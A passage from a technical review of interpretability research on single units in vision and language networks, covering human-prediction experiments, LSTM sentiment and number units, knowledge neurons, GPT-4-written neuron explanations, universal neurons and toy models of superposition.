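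Borowski and colleagues also made the task deliberately easy by taking the new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range, so they regarded the results as an upper bound. Participants could succeed even when a unit had more than one meaning. With unit 55, a participant could answer correctly by matching a new car to a car among the references, without noticing that the cats were unrelated. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right picture for some of the harder units.

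### Larger networks and harder pictures

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the experiment with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from online workers. There were two reasons to expect newer networks to do better. A larger network has more units, so it might not have to combine several features in one unit. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use the same features.

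Units were no easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more pictures. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million pictures to 400 million. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for all of them. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old, and the two newest designs were somewhat harder. The networks' classification accuracy varied from about 60 to 85 per cent but did not predict people's scores with photographs. With visualizations, people tended to score lower on the more accurate networks.

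In most networks, a unit's layer made little difference to how easy it was to interpret. In the two CLIP networks, however, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than those in earlier ones. Goh and colleagues sampled units from the last convolutional layer, so their figure of 76 per cent probably should not be extended to CLIP as a whole.

The most damaging result came when Zimmermann and colleagues, testing two networks, replaced the most extreme test pictures with slightly less extreme ones. These came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so they still activated the unit more than 99 per cent of pictures do. People's scores fell sharply with photographs as references and nearly to chance with visualizations. Scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people found easy with the most extreme pictures were not necessarily easy with less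 extreme ones.

This experimentally supports Gale and colleagues' complaint about object detectors, that a unit's top pictures reveal little about the rest of its responses. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair, since strong and moderate activations might come from different kinds of picture. They thought this unlikely because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. But activations from two kinds of picture can overlap and still form a smooth curve, so polysemantic units may explain some of the low scores, though they would still be hard to interpret.

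Above-chance performance also does not establish that individual units are easier to interpret than other directions. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out codes spread over many units. Running the same trials on random directions would show how much of the 80 per cent accuracy is due to the units' own axes.

### Misleading visualizations and learned features

Visualizations have a further weakness that does not depend on human judgement. Zimmermann and colleagues report that Geirhos and others demonstrated in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable and might mislead. For example, a hypothetical unit could add two signals, one that responds moderately to dogs and one that responds enormously to a striped pattern that never occurs in photographs. Visualization would produce stripes, although the unit works as a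 dog detector on every photograph the network is likely to receive. Someone who could edit the network could add the second signal on purpose and choose which picture the visualization would show.

Even if everything in an optimized picture caused the unit to respond, the picture may not show what the unit does in practice. This matters less for the curve detectors, because the hand labels, the drawings and the weights do not rely on optimized pictures, although the check on Cammarata's missed curves does. Some units, including many in CLIP, are known only from a visualization and a few top photographs, and their interpretation has to rest mostly on the photographs.

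More recent work has largely turned from units to learned directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few such directions, called features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps left by the single units. The method also split some polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings. So even in the best-supported family of meaningful units, some curve detectors are directions that combine several units.

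Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, compared features with raw units in transformers that process images. They rated 640 randomly mixed visualizations of both per layer, without knowing which were which. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the features more interpretable in every layer. Some features in the second layer were curve detectors, each tuned to a different angle, and together they covered the full circle.

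They also measured how well a small selection of components could reproduce the network's score for the correct class. In the standard network, units recovered 61 per cent of that score and features 94 per cent, averaged over selections of different sizes. Both comparisons probably understate how well units can perform, since the "raw units" appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. Hidden units that follow a nonlinearity might have done better.

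Kim and colleagues asked people to rate interpretability rather than make predictions, so their scores cannot be compared with the 80 per cent that Zimmermann and colleagues found for units. People might rate a feature as perfectly clear from its strongest examples and still fail to predict its response at the 99th percentile, as happened with units.

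## Single units in language models, 2015–2024

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its training text has no labels for quotations, plural subjects or bad reviews, so a hidden unit that tracks one of these does so because it helps with prediction. A unit's proposed meaning is also easier to test with text than with photographs, because a researcher can change a single word in a sentence.

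### Cells that keep track of quotation marks

The language models of the mid-2010s were mostly recurrent networks, like Elman's, and read a text one piece at a time. The most popular kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), gives each hidden unit a memory cell that holds one number. At each step, the cell's new value is f × (old value) + i × (proposed value). The network recomputes the gates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, at every step. While f is 1 and i is 0, the cell's value stays the same. The gates act on each cell separately, so an LSTM has a privileged basis, much like a layer with ReLU.

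Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in Linux source code. They coloured the text by the value of individual cells and found several cells that were easy to interpret. One started high at the beginning of a line and fell with each character until the next line began. Others were active inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if", and one rose with the depth of the code's indentation.

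The quotation cell is the most impressive of these because it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the error signal during training reached back only 100. It had apparently learned a rule that also worked on quotations longer than training could directly teach. But Karpathy and colleagues presented these cells as examples. They did not count how many cells had a readable meaning, or silence the quotation cell to see whether the network then failed to close quotations.

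### The sentiment unit

For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever spent a month training a much larger LSTM, with 4,096 units, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the units' final values, and found that it relied on one unit much more than the others.

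A threshold on this single unit classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit's values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

The two percentages show that the sentiment unit is nearly sufficient on its own, but not that it is the only place the network stores sentiment. The other 4,095 units might hold the same information, in which case adding them to the sentiment unit would also improve the score very little. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in 2019 by removing the unit and found that a classifier lost little accuracy without it, which shows that other units also carried sentiment.

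There is better evidence that the network used the unit. Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. At 1 the reviews were positive, and at −1 they were mostly negative, with an occasional cheerful sentence. This is compatible with the removal result, because a unit can push the output strongly in one direction when forced to an extreme, even if other units can replace it when it is removed. Bowers and colleagues had found the same thing in their unit for the letter "x".

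The interpretation of the unit as representing sentiment is also less certain outside reviews, the only text the model was trained on. The model was no better than earlier methods at judging whether a sentence is subjective. The unit may therefore represent sentiment throughout reviews but not in all English text.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) later described a direction for sentiment in the residual stream of the transformer GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 OpenAI model. Individual units still had interpretable meanings, but more specific ones. One activated at "however" after something negative, another at negative words after a contraction such as "don't", and a third at "not hesitate". Each added to the sentiment direction. The paper calls these examples anecdotal. If they are typical, a direction represents a concept with an everyday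 word, such as sentiment, while individual units have the narrower meanings that Smolensky expected.

### Two units for singular and plural

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough study of single units in a recurrent language model. It examined a network with two layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia, to find out how it predicted the verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the verb must agree with "boy" rather than the nearer "cars".

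They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked how often the network still gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Two units, 988 and 776, had far larger effects than any others. A dash in the table means accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
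| The boy greets … | 100% | – | – |
| The boys greet … | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets … | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets … | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car greet … | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet … | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |

In the Wikipedia network, unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. Lakretz and colleagues called them grandmother cells, borrowing Bowers's term. Elman's analysis had left open whether the subject's number is spread over many units or encoded in one. Lakretz and colleagues settled the question for this network, where single units carried much of the information about number.

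The network still got agreement right in simple sentences after both ablations because ten other units stored the number of the most recent noun. That is enough for "the boys greet", but it gives the wrong answer after "the boys near the car". Ablating these ten units together reduced accuracy on simple sentences more than ablating random sets of the same size did. The network therefore had a nearly local code for number over long distances and a more distributed one over short distances, which makes it difficult to say how the network as a whole represents number.

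Unit 1150 controls when the two long-distance units, 776 and 988, ignore new input. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb, even when another verb comes in between, and drops straight afterwards. While it is active, its weights to units 776 and 988 push their f gates towards 1 and their i gates towards 0, so they keep the subject's number and store nothing new. This fits the joint-use claim well, because unit 988 has a readable meaning but would store the wrong noun's number without a signal about when to store.

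Harding's third criterion is that a representation can be wrong, but a wrong output doesn't prove that a particular unit misrepresented anything. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-distance units nearly always encoded the right grammatical number even when the network chose the wrong verb form. They suspected that the short-distance units had interfered.

These are strong counterexamples to the every-unit claim, at least for the sentence types tested, but they provide little evidence about typical units. Lakretz and colleagues identified a small group of units that tracked syntax, and of these only unit 1150 had activity that was easy to interpret. The study also shows that ablation on ordinary text can fail to reveal a unit's role. On a collection of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing the singular unit, 988, had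 no comparable effect.

### Where the units are in a transformer

Transformers soon replaced recurrent networks. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token in the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. The attention layers move information between tokens, while the feed-forward layers process each token separately and contain the hidden units.

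Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write a feed-forward layer's output as a sum of contributions from individual units. If h is the token's vector, unit i has the activation aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h), where kᵢ is the unit's vector of input weights and σ is the nonlinearity. The layer adds the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, where vᵢ is the unit's vector of output weights. Each unit therefore reads from one direction and writes to another, and a researcher can try to interpret either.

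The basic version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, has 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 units each, or 36,864 units in total. Its residual stream has only 768 coordinates. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied feed-forward units because they form a privileged basis. Some papers also use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream, which in theory has no such basis.

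### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the feed-forward units that BERT uses to recall a fact. They built on a proposal by Geva and others that a feed-forward layer works like a memory. Each unit's input weights match a pattern, and its output weights are what the layer retrieves when that pattern appears.

For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave every unit a score. They raised the unit's activation from zero to its actual value w in small steps and added up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

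score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

For each of several differently worded prompts about the same fact, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the units that scored at least a fifth as high as the top-scoring unit. It then kept only the units that most of the prompts had in common, which should remove units that respond to the wording.

Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 units per fact, after adjusting the last threshold until the average fell between two and five. The average therefore does not show that BERT stores a fact in four units.

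| Change to a fact's units | Effect on the probability of the right answer | Same change to the most active units |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −29% | −1.5% |
| Doubled | +31% | −1.3% |

The first row is not very surprising, because Dai and colleagues selected units whose removal lowers the probability. The integral in their score equals P(w) − P(0), which is exactly how much the probability falls when a unit is silenced on its own. The second row is more informative, because the method does not guarantee that doubling a unit will raise the probability.

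The evidence that the units are specific to their facts also does not depend on how the units were selected. Two facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09 units on average, while two facts with the same relation shared 1.23. On sentences from the web, the units were much more active when the text mentioned both halves of the fact than when it mentioned only the first. When Dai and colleagues tried to rewrite facts by changing the output weights of about four units, BERT gave the new answer in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they changed random units.

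Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The search found the plural unit for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun that they tried, and for no singular pair. Silencing it made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which were not used in the search.

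It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually goes with plurals but is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the unit reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Their more damaging result is that silencing such units rarely changed the model's choice. Accuracy on the four agreement tests they report fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. They cite a similar result from another group, whose edits of this kind to facts succeeded 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the data.

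Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward units store patterns of word use that a linguist can often interpret, but not knowledge. This is mostly an argument about the word "knowledge". The result is rather favourable to the view that single units carry interpretable meaning, since a unit that promotes words that go with plurals has a clear meaning. The small effects of changing such units support the claim that the model uses many units jointly, because its final decision depends mostly on the rest of the model. By contrast, removing one unit from Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM reduced the network to guessing on the hard sentences.

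Researchers still use the method. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends it to models that also process images, and reports that finding units strongly tied to a particular fact requires comparing activations as well as attribution scores.

### One unit with a different meaning in each collection

All the studies described so far began with a concept and searched for its unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) instead picked units and looked at what activated them, using 624,712 sentences from four collections of text.

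The sentences that most activated unit 221 had a different theme in each collection of text. Those from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have been confident that its theme was what the unit represented.

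Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common this was. Annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as individual units. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same result for images, but without a proper control.

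A list of top examples looks convincing because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. Sentences about songs lie close together, as do sentences about battles. If one sentence in a cluster lies far out along some direction, its neighbours do too, and they fill the top ten. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster that lies furthest out differs between datasets.

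It is a mistake to infer what a scale measures from the few items at its end, because those items can share a theme that the scale doesn't measure. The northernmost towns in Italy are Alpine and mostly German-speaking, while the northernmost in Britain are on windy islands, but "north" doesn't mean either of those things. In the Quora dataset, the top ten sentences were 0.006 per cent of the total.

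The illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the 1 per cent of Quora sentences that lay furthest from the others. Those sentences could have strengthened the illusion by scoring highly for everything, and they had filled 48 per cent of all the places in the top tens. The annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, since one found a pattern in 56 per cent of sets and another found more than one per set.

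Unit 221 may still carry meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also split the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent across the bands. In any one collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs, against 1.7 per cent by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. A minority of the patterns therefore hold across contexts, but a list of top examples is a poor way to find them.

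The "units" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output, not feed-forward units. The finding that they were only as interpretable as random directions may therefore be weak evidence about units that follow a nonlinearity, which in vision networks were much more interpretable than random directions. The lesson about top examples applies beyond this study. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a unit that seemed to detect horse racing until researchers tested it on newly written sentences and found that it also responded to other kinds of racing.

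### Explanations written by a language model

Interpreting units by hand is too slow for a model that has hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to interpret units in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

1. GPT-4 sees excerpts of text with a unit's activation marked on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
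2. GPT-4 then reads other excerpts and uses only the explanation to guess the unit's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A perfect simulation scores 1.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" scored explanations for about 300,000 units. About 1,700 explanations, or 0.6 per cent, reached 0.8, the paper's threshold for an explanation that accounts for most of a unit's strongest activity.

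This count covered a whole language model, as the typical-unit claim requires, but it supports the claim less strongly than it first appears to. A unit may score low because it has no simple meaning, or because GPT-4 failed to find its meaning or to simulate the unit. The 0.6 per cent is therefore better read as the share of units that this method explained well than as the share that have a meaning.

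High scores were also unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the 1,700 best explanations in two ways. They wrote sentences containing the concept to see whether the unit responded, and searched a large body of text for whatever activated the unit to see whether it matched the explanation.

The units responded to 64 per cent of the instances of their concept, and 50 per cent of the inputs that activated them were instances of it. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall because they treat the explanation as a prediction about the unit. If the unit is treated as a detector of the concept, the first figure is recall and the second is precision. The "days of the week" unit responded to "Wednesday" and to a word in a sentence about Philadelphia, but it did not respond to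 "Thursday". Among these 300 units, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with a better result (the correlation was −0.1).

The scoring method explains much of the gap. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with the unit's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong for half the instances it covers. The five strongest excerpts would all contain "2000", so they would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, which is the usual problem with top examples. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

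Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the units in the way the explanations suggested. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". If a unit represents the year, giving it the activation it had for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tried tasks of this type for numbers, verbs, times and places, which covered 27 per cent of the explanations, and found no single unit whose replacement changed the answer as predicted. Replacing many units at once did change answers as predicted, but on most tasks units chosen using GPT-4's explanations did no better than units chosen at random. Units chosen because their measured activity followed the concept did much better. In the first layer, the best fifth of these, still hundreds of units, accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

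This test can miss single units that the model relies on. A unit that responds to years in general has about the same activation for 2000 as for 2023, so swapping the two values would change nothing. The negative result is therefore good evidence that no single unit tested carries the particular year, but weaker evidence that units for years in general have no role.

Choi and others improved the automatic descriptions in 2024. Shafran and colleagues cite that work among the evidence that single activations often correspond to concepts people can understand, but they add that the same units help represent several concepts. Better descriptions should raise the figures of 64 and 50 per cent where the old ones were badly worded. They can't help where a unit responds to unrelated things, and they don't show whether the model uses the unit.

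### Sparse probes and units that recur

Gurnee and colleagues began with more than 100 features that they could label in advance, such as "this text is French" or "this text is Python code", rather than relying on top examples or written explanations. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect these features. Each probe could use at most k units, so setting k = 1 identified the best single unit for a feature. They did this in seven models of the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

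Researchers measured the probes' precision and recall on unseen text to diagnose what a unit responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit is polysemantic, or that its real feature is broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit responds to a narrower feature, such as French nouns instead of French. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones, because a unit for people in general will pass a test for politicians that contrasts their names with random words.

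Gurnee and colleagues found that many units in early layers responded to many unrelated phrases, and that the model represented a compound such as "social security" by a combination of several units. In middle layers, they found units that seemed to be dedicated to one feature of the context, such as Python code. Larger models needed fewer units per feature on average, but the effect varied by feature. As the models grew, some features gained their own unit, others split into finer features, and many did not change.

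This result is more useful for assessing the typical-unit claim than a single percentage, because it indicates where in a model the claim is likely to hold. It doesn't give a count, because the search started from a list of features and could not identify units whose features were not on it. Gurnee and colleagues also wrote that they could not yet firmly conclude whether a dedicated unit has only one meaning, since that requires ruling out every other kind of input.

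In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared units across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, a method that needed no list of features. They computed the correlation between every pair of units from different models over 100 million tokens. Between 1 and 5 per cent of the units had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found no such matches between their NETtalk networks.

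The recurring units usually had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Some were easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activated them. One type raised or lowered the probability of a particular set of next tokens, another made the model more or less certain of its prediction, and a third switched off attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move their own kind of information. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activated such a unit could easily judge it meaningless.

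A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced these units in five new models. They appeared early in training, and over 80 per cent of those present at one stage were still universal at the next. Ablating them, especially those in the first layer, significantly worsened the models' predictions.

The 1 to 5 per cent is the share of units that have a counterpart in other models, though people sometimes take it as the share that mean something. If one model divided French among its units by grammar and another by topic, all of those units would be interpretable, but none would have a counterpart in the other model.

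## Superposition as an explanation of polysemantic units, 2022–2026

Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that InceptionV1 uses the same units for dogs and cars so that it can represent more features than it has units. They called this superposition, but no one had clearly shown a network learning to do it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic looked for it in networks small enough for the researchers to choose the features themselves.

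### The toy model

The input is a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature's direction is its column of W. The hidden vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a bias from b and applies ReLU. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature's error weighted by an amount the experimenters choose.

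Features represented by directions at right angles do not affect each other's readings, but m dimensions allow only m such directions. If the network uses more, some directions overlap, and an active feature changes the readings of others, an effect called interference. In a version without the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of representing extra features, so the network learns only the m most important ones. With the ReLU, negative interference does no harm when only one feature is active, because the ReLU replaces the negative reading with zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference by pushing the reading below zero before the ReLU is applied.

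### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives them the coordinates (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so the dot product of any two is −0.5. With the bias at zero, the network produces the following values.

| Active features | h | Wᵀh | Output |
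|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly. When two are active, it recovers each at half its value. When all three are active, the hidden vector is the same as when none are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder could tell these two cases apart. This ambiguity is the superposition catastrophe that Bowers described for words in short-term memory.

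Both hidden coordinates respond to more than one feature. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, and the second is 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Someone who examined them one at a time would call them polysemantic.

This arrangement is worthwhile when features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and is independently on with probability p. The triangle's expected squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give A and B a dimension each and always output the average value for C, giving an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error when p is below one third. Its error is 0.004 when each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.048 for the alternative, but 0.56 when each is on half the time, compared with 0.25.

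The decoder's nonlinearity is essential in a small case that Shi and colleagues work through, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, but no linear decoder accounts for more than half of either feature's variance. A linear probe, which many studies of language models use, could therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer represents well.

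### The transition as features become rarer

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five input features of different importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

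In an experiment on networks with two features and one dimension, ten networks were trained at each combination of the features' rarity and the second feature's importance. The networks ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The boundaries are sharp because, according to the accompanying calculations, each arrangement has its own error curve and the best arrangement switches where two curves cross.

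Which features overlap also depends on which ones occur together. The toy networks tended to put features that always occurred together at right angles, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. This fits Olah and colleagues' observation that dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place in a picture. The neat geometric arrangements may matter less, since *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that they are probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

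### From hidden coordinates to hidden units

The coordinates in this basic model are weak evidence about hidden units, because no nonlinearity acts on them and the hidden space has no privileged basis. For any rotation O, replacing W with OW leaves the output unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. Rotating the triangle therefore changes how strongly each coordinate responds to A, B and C, but not what the network outputs.

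No rotation makes the triangle readable, though, because at most one of its three directions can lie along an axis. In the fur-and-wheels example at the start of this report, by contrast, rotating the polysemantic units back gave each feature its own unit again. Having more features than units forces some units to be polysemantic, but polysemantic units do not imply that there are more features than units, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses.

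*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and attributes polysemantic units in general to the choice of axes. Its examples include a unit in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. This explanation would suit a layer whose axes are arbitrary, but it fits less well with Network Dissection, in which rotating a layer removed most of its detectors.

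To study units with a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They gave the network ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. For each level of feature rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

| How often each feature is active | Features with their own unit | Features that share units |
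|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None |
| 20–50% | 3 | 3 features in 2 units |
| 15% | 2 | 5 features in 3 units |
| 12% | 1 | 6 features in 4 units |
| 5–8% | None | 8 features in 5 units |
| 4% or less | None | Each feature is a pair of units |

In this experiment, the same architecture and training procedure produce monosemantic units, polysemantic units or both, depending on the data. When both occur, the most important features each have their own unit, and the less important ones share units.

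Five units form exactly ten pairs, and each unit belongs to four of them, so in the last row each unit can help encode four features. One active unit narrows the possibilities to four features, and the second identifies which of them is present. Hinton and colleagues' word sets use the same kind of code, so the last row is an example of the joint-use claim. In this case the code arose through training, without anyone designing it.

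The result in the first row matches a different finding from the older debate, by Bowers and colleagues, whose networks developed more word units when they had to hold more words at once. In the toy model, features get their own units when many of them are active together. In both cases, mixing items in the same units causes more errors when several items are present.

A weakness of this experiment is that the hidden ReLU does not help the network and only restricts how it can store the features. If the hidden units have biases, training makes the biases positive, and the units behave linearly. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the nonlinearity. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this takes two units per feature without superposition. They found that networks could also compute absolute values in superposition,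 so features can share units during computation as well as storage.

### Which features share a unit

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the dimensions of a layer as a limited budget. They defined the capacity that feature i receives as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the triangle has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the three together use up the two dimensions.

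A network with the lowest possible error allocates its limited capacity where it reduces the error most. For features that share dimensions, a little more capacity must reduce the error equally whichever feature receives it, or else moving capacity from one feature to another would reduce the error further. A very important feature gets a full dimension because adding capacity up to that point still reduces the error by more than this shared rate, while an unimportant feature gets none because even the first bit of capacity would reduce the error by less.

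Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. If a feature has importance v, it shares dimensions when

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

Here λ is a cut-off that depends on how many dimensions are available, and k is the feature's kurtosis, which is high when most of its variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature takes a positive or negative value of fixed size with probability p and is otherwise zero, k is 1/p. Such a feature, if active 5 per cent of the time, therefore shares when its importance is between about λ/10 and λ. No feature shares if its k is 3 or less, which for this kind of feature means being active at least a third of the time.

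This account mostly complements the superposition explanation by describing which features end up in superposition. As in the toy model, the most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between share. But the features in this network form one large, fairly irregular group instead of separate pairs and polygons, so the architecture probably affects how many meanings a typical unit has.

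### Sharing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. Training starts from random weights, so each feature is initially connected slightly more strongly to one unit than to the others. If training also rewards sparse codes, that connection tends to grow until no other unit represents the feature. Two unrelated features can have their strongest initial connection to the same unit, and training may then strengthen both connections, making the unit polysemantic.

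In a layer of m units representing n features, the expected number of units shared by such accidents is about n²/4m. Two features start with the same strongest unit with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/2m pairs collide. In half of these collisions, the two weights have opposite signs, and the unit stays shared because the ReLU on the output removes the negative interference. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Simulations with layers of these sizes closely matched the formula.

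Accidental sharing does little harm in this setting because no two features are ever active on the same input. The hidden units in these simulations also have no ReLU, so a shared unit has a positive activation for one feature and a negative activation for the other. A unit followed by a ReLU could not represent the second feature with a negative activation, so the calculation does not directly explain unit 55 of InceptionV1, which responds strongly to both cats and cars. According to Lecomte and colleagues, noise in the hidden units can also cause accidental sharing. They present such accidents as a cause of polysemanticity that can operate alongside superposition.

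### Codes over groups of units

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied how networks compute with shared units, mostly in networks with one hidden layer that learned logical formulas. In their theory, each formula has a code, a set of hidden units that all receive the formula's inputs and perform the same computation.

In one example, the formula "x₃ and x₆" is coded by units 4 and 10. Both inputs connect to both units with a weight of 1, and each unit computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are on. If "x₂ and x₄" is coded by units 4 and 7, unit 4 adds up all four inputs, so it also comes on when only x₂ and x₃ are on, although neither formula is true. Units 7 and 10 stay off, so the next layer can avoid the mistake by requiring both units of a code to be on.

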